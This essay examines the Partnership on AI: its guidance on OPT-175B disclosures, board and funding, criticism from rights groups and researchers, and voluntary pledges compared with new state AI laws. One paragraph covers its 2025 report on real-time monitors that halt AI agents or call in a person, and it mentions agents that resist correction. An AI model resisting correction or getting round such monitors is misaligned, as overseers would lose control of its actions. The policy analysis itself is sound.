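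A year later Meta cited this advice when it released OPT-175B, a language model about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3. *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) says the company was following the Partnership's guidelines by publishing its notes on the model's development, including a daily logbook, and the technical paper, *OPT* (2022), says the same. The notes showed how much computing power Meta had used and how much human work it took to keep the training running, details that developers usually left out.

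Meta's disclosures closely match the white paper's recommendations for what individual researchers should report, so this was more than a polite citation. The Partnership on AI's *Recommendations in Practice* also quotes Susan Zhang, one of the lead researchers, as saying that her team had been "fortunate to have PAI's thoughtful recommendations". But Meta was a founding company and had taken part in the consultations, which made it an unusually favorable test case. Meta also cited guidance from a US standards agency and its own commitment to open science, and it might have published much the same material without the Partnership.

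The release also shows how little the advice restricted what a company could do. Meta's researchers found that the model readily produced toxic language and harmful stereotypes, but they chose not to apply the known remedies because they wanted to reproduce GPT-3 as it was. Meta did limit the full model to non-commercial research and screen requests for access, and the researchers wrote that the technology was not ready for commercial use. All of this is compatible with the white paper, which advised researchers to be open about risks and left the decision to publish with them. One release is not evidence that research leaders or conferences followed the recommendations addressed to them, or that better disclosure reduced misuse.

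### AI agents since 2025

The Partnership's recent safety work deals with AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending messages or moving money instead of only producing text. In September 2025 it published *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, written partly by employees of OpenAI and Microsoft. The report recommends automated monitors that watch an agent as it works and either stop it or call in a person when something looks wrong. It recommends the strictest monitoring where the stakes are high, the action is hard to undo, or the agent has wide freedom to choose its tools. In 2026 the Partnership reported that common software for building agents does not consistently keep the records that such monitoring needs. Madhulika Srikumar, who leads its safety programme, argued that limits set in advance only work for failures that designers can predict (Srikumar, *We Can't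 Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*). Horvitz had made a similar point about "unknown unknowns" in 2016. Since then, the idea of safety has widened from whether a system's advice is reliable to whether people can stop a system that is acting on its own. That is closer to the problem of losing control, although the 2025 report mainly covers agents that make mistakes, not agents that resist correction.

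## Could a body founded by companies hold them to account?

In the week of the launch, Horvitz promised that the Partnership would be a "fiercely independent" nonprofit. Xconomy noted that the founding companies did not disclose how much money they had pledged. Parloff reported that the board would have ten members, one from each of the five companies and the rest from universities and nonprofits. The companies did not intend the Partnership to lobby, and they gave it no power to inspect members' products or punish members that ignored its advice. Any independence would have to come from the balance of its board and the terms on which it took money.

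### The board and the money

Apple's arrival in January 2017 gave the companies six seats, and the Partnership added six outside directors to match. TechNewsWorld listed them:

- Dario Amodei of OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory
- Subbarao Kambhampati of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence
- Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley
- Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU)
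- Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation
- Jason Furman, an economist who had advised President Obama

Horvitz said in Nextgov's *A Massive AI Partnership Is Tapping Civil Rights and Economic Experts* (2017) that the existing board had chosen the outside directors for their expertise in civil rights, economics and open research. That board consisted of company representatives, so the companies picked the people who were supposed to balance them. Their choices included at least one skeptic, Rose, who ran the ACLU's Massachusetts branch and said she would leave if the Partnership turned out to be toothless. She was still a director after Finlay became chief executive in late 2021, and by then she chaired the committee that nominates new directors.

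The equal split between company directors and outsiders gave neither side control. If the board votes by simple majority, the six directors on either side can block a decision by voting together, so a bold position is easier to stop than to adopt. The distinction between the two sides has also changed since 2017. OpenAI now sells some of the world's most capable models, and Amodei runs its competitor Anthropic.

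While Horvitz was chair, the board changed its bylaws to let it grow to 18 members over three years. The change also opened the business seats to companies other than the founders, according to the Partnership on AI's *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*. This weakened the founders' control over those seats but kept the balance between businesses and other organisations.

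The Partnership on AI treats each company's main contribution as a general donation, which the company cannot earmark for a particular project. This rule, together with the board's distance from individual projects, should stop a company from buying a finding. But the Partnership still needs the companies' money, which made up 53% of its revenue in 2025, with philanthropy supplying the other 47%, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). The staff could reasonably worry about offending several large members at once, even if none of those members ever broke a rule.

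### Private talks about public harm

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who writes about the damage algorithms can do, objected before the Partnership had a name. She had read Markoff's report, in which unnamed insiders said the companies wanted AI research to benefit people. She complained in *Tech industry self-regulates AI ethics in secret meetings*, a post on her blog mathbabe, that the public could not see how these people thought about benefit and harm, whom they expected AI to harm, or how they would measure it. "This should be an open, public discussion," she wrote.

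Four weeks later the founders published their names and the tenets, and in 2017 they began to admit outside organisations. Their press release, in eBay's *Partnership on AI Strengthens its Network of Partners and Announce First Initiatives*, described the enlarged board as balanced between companies and independent sectors. Membership reached 100 organisations as the Partnership entered its third year, according to its *New Partners To Bolster Perspective For Responsible AI*. VentureBeat reported that by October 2020 more than half the members were nonprofit, civic or human-rights groups.

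Bringing in outsiders answers O'Neil's complaint about secrecy better than her complaint about who defines harm, because company researchers had already written the tenets when the outsiders joined. VentureBeat found that the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to a policy paper. Members may speak more frankly when they are not named, but the public cannot tell which company argued for softer wording.

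A seat in a working group is also of little use to an organisation that cannot spare anyone to fill it. Lyons told Congress in 2018 that civil-society groups faced "unique challenges" because much of the work was voluntary, and that the Partnership was developing a programme to support them. After a forum in Geneva in July 2026, the Partnership acknowledged that civil society and people from poorer countries still often could not attend meetings on AI governance, including its own, because the meetings were held in expensive cities (*Responsible AI Takes Shape*, 2026).

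### Access Now and the sixth tenet

Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, joined with cautious hopes about three years after the launch. It said at the time that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and that governments also had to create and enforce binding safeguards.

Access Now resigned from the Partnership on 13 October 2020. In its letter to the Partnership's leaders, it wrote that it had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and had seen no sign that the Partnership changed member companies' attitude or got them to consult civil society systematically. It added that members disagreed so much that the resulting publications were of little use to an organisation with strong positions of its own. Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership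 would not support one.

Lyons replied through VentureBeat that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years and that changing an industry takes time. As signs of progress, she said that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a deepfake detection contest that the Partnership oversaw, and that its work on fairness had influenced how some companies dealt with fairness problems internally. She declined to name those companies.

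Neither example answers the complaint well. A contest to detect other people's fakes did not require Facebook or Microsoft to give anything up, and outsiders cannot check a claim about unnamed companies. Access Now's letter is also limited evidence, since it came from one member that had belonged for about a year and wanted a ban many other members would never accept. But the Partnership was best placed to cite a case in which membership had led a company to give something up by changing its conduct, and Lyons did not cite one.

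Facial recognition was a good test of the sixth tenet, in which members promised to oppose AI that would violate human rights. Access Now held that using the technology for mass surveillance was fundamentally incompatible with those rights. If Access Now was right, the tenet committed Amazon and Microsoft, two of the best-known vendors, to opposing some uses of their own products. The ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all members, had led or supported bans. The Partnership published an educational guide to the technology but took no position on whether anyone should use it. Lyons said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most impact.

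Nobody had the job of deciding what the tenet meant, so it required nothing of either side. Vendors could keep selling, rights groups could keep campaigning for bans, and all of them could sincerely claim to respect it. Amazon and Microsoft did suspend sales to American police in June 2020, but this was during the largest protests in US history, and Lyons did not include the decision among her examples. The Partnership's silence can be defended on the ground that its members honestly disagreed about what human rights demand, but that defence implies that the tenet applies only where the members already agree.

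The Partnership had also avoided the question of how AI concentrates power in large technology companies, which concerned its founders even more directly. Lyons told VentureBeat that it had done no research on this, although it had begun a project on sharing AI's economic gains more widely. A week before Access Now resigned, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives had concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google were monopolies, and that AI had helped large technology companies extend their advantage.

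Other rights groups have left too. Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch were members in 2020 but are not among the Partners listed in the 2025 annual report. Their reasons may have differed from Access Now's. The ACLU and Article 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, are still listed.

### Do ethics bodies delay law?

Rodrigo Ochigame made a more serious charge than Access Now's, drawing on 14 months as a student researcher at the MIT Media Lab, which was a Partner. In The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), Ochigame argued that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legal limits on controversial products. In Ochigame's account, the companies could accept mild rules that required technical adjustments, or no rules at all, but they opposed bans. Discussion of bias and fairness suited them because a company can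 adjust a biased product and keep selling it.

Ochigame's evidence about the Partnership comes mainly from one episode. A California bill, S.B. 10, abolished cash bail and expanded the use of algorithms that score the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. In November 2018, seven months after Lyons told Congress that the Partnership was "not a lobbying organization", its staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on the bill for the Judicial Council of California. The staff wrote that they saw "room to impact this legislation". Ochigame accepted that this might not meet the legal definition of lobbying.

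Ochigame and three colleagues opposed such algorithms altogether, partly because of the bias in arrest records. They thought the draft statement made it look as if better data could solve the problem. One colleague wrote that no nonprofit had "any power in PAI". Joichi Ito, the lab's director, complained in a private message that the Partnership's people "water down stuff we try to say". The staff added to the final version that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. The researchers urged Ito to pull the lab out of the Partnership, but it stayed.

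The quoted emails make Ochigame's account better evidence than a general complaint, though Ochigame selected them and was a party to the quarrel. The Partnership's later work counts partly against the charge, since an organisation that wanted to legitimise risk scores would be unlikely to have published the 2019 report on such tools or the brief against PATTERN. Ochigame's narrower point still holds, because the report's list of minimum requirements implies that a good enough tool would be acceptable, a view the lab's researchers rejected.

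Ochigame also pointed out that none of the Partnership's major companies sold tools for pretrial decisions, while Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft all had facial recognition businesses. The Partnership criticised risk scores but took no position on facial recognition, which fits those commercial interests. But its members were also more divided over facial recognition than over risk scores, which would also explain the choice even if no company was protecting its sales.

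It is harder to show that bodies like the Partnership delay law. An opinion piece in Quartz treated the Partnership as an example of companies shaping the ethics of their own technology, and compared this to letting an arms maker write the rules of warfare. The companies' wish to prevent broad regulation is well documented. But in 2019, when voluntary principles were already widespread, San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley in California and Somerville in Massachusetts all banned facial recognition. Microsoft lobbied for a milder law in Washington state under its own name, without needing the Partnership.

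Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, told Wired that public officials had to rediscover their purpose as "an indispensable counterweight to industry power", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *How Tech Companies Are Shaping the Rules Governing AI* (2019). He was talking about industry's influence on AI rules and research in general, not about the Partnership. His point holds even if everyone at the Partnership meant well, because a voluntary body does harm when officials treat its existence as a reason to do nothing.

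### The case for voluntary standards

Companies know things about their systems that legislators do not, and a group that includes them can publish advice before a legislature has agreed on definitions. The Partnership has sometimes done this. It published guidance in 2023 on releasing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products, while California's law on the most advanced of these models took effect only in January 2026. The Partnership also persuaded 18 organisations to write case studies of how they applied its framework for AI-generated media. According to the Partnership, they included Adobe, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. The case studies contain detail that outsiders seldom get, but in them the companies were describing their own conduct.

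Law can later adopt what voluntary bodies have worked out. In 2025 the Partnership contributed to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the European Commission then confirmed that the code met the requirements of the EU's AI Act. It is unclear how much of the text the Partnership influenced, but its advice could matter most when it informs regulation in this way.

That route depends on somebody wanting a law, and participants at the Geneva forum repeatedly argued for making better use of existing frameworks before creating new ones. One speaker suggested that US consumer-protection rules might already cover payments by AI agents, and that building the technical means to apply them mattered more than drafting new law. That may well be right about payments, but the forum's leading example of an existing framework was the United Nations' principles on business and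 human rights. The Partnership conceded that many companies had not formally committed to these principles and that enforcement was inconsistent even among those that had.

### The plan to measure progress

The Partnership's leadership is now less closely tied to its founding companies. Aythora, named in March 2026, is the first chair from outside them. The vice-chairs are Premkumar Natarajan, of the bank Capital One, and Turner Lee. But the founders Amazon, Apple, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all still had directors on the board at the end of 2025.

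In July 2026 the Partnership on AI announced two projects to find out whether commitments produce results. Finlay said in the announcement that the field had enough principles: "What it lacks is proof" (Partnership on AI, 2026). Organisations will record their actions and the results in a Global AI Progress Hub, which will open to the public in spring 2027. An annual report will then assess whether those actions work, using methods guided by a working group of Partners and outsiders.

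This comes closer than anything in the 2016 plan to the independent assessments that the Global Network Initiative requires of its members, but it is still much weaker. Organisations volunteer their own records, so one with something to hide can leave it out or decline to take part, and the Partnership will be judging companies that supply about half its revenue.

The Partnership on AI has published results its funders might not welcome. Two of its researchers, Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya, reviewed more than 150 sources to see how openly 13 providers of foundation models documented the effects of their products, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). The leading providers had made significant progress in sharing how people use their models. Most others had made only limited progress in reporting incidents and policy violations, and the public still did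 not know how common serious incidents were. No provider had published research on the risk of abuse among workers in its supply chain. But the main ratings in the Partnership's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) compare "practice leaders" with "the rest of the field", which puts little pressure on any single company.

### Duties in law

Three American states have now made some of this advice law. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois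 passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The difference between voluntary participation and legal duties is clearest in the handling of incidents. A company whose system fails can choose whether to submit the case to the AI Incident Database, though a journalist may discover the failure anyway. Under the New York law, a large developer will have three days to report a critical failure and can be fined if it doesn't. Large developers in Illinois will also have to undergo audits, whereas contributing to the Progress Hub is voluntary.

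Companies still make promises at the federal level. In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with the White House on internal controls and independent audits. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but that the parties announced no way to enforce it. Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked, so the pledge takes the place of a law that might have been passed. This is close to what Ochigame feared, though the deadlock has other causes. In December, Microsoft and several of the same companies signed ten more principles drafted by a British-American policy foundation, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

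The state laws apply only to large developers of the most advanced models, so they don't cover a police force that buys facial recognition from a smaller company. The Partnership also warned in its transparency report that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly have companies disclose information privately. It can press companies to tell the public as well, but it cannot force them to.
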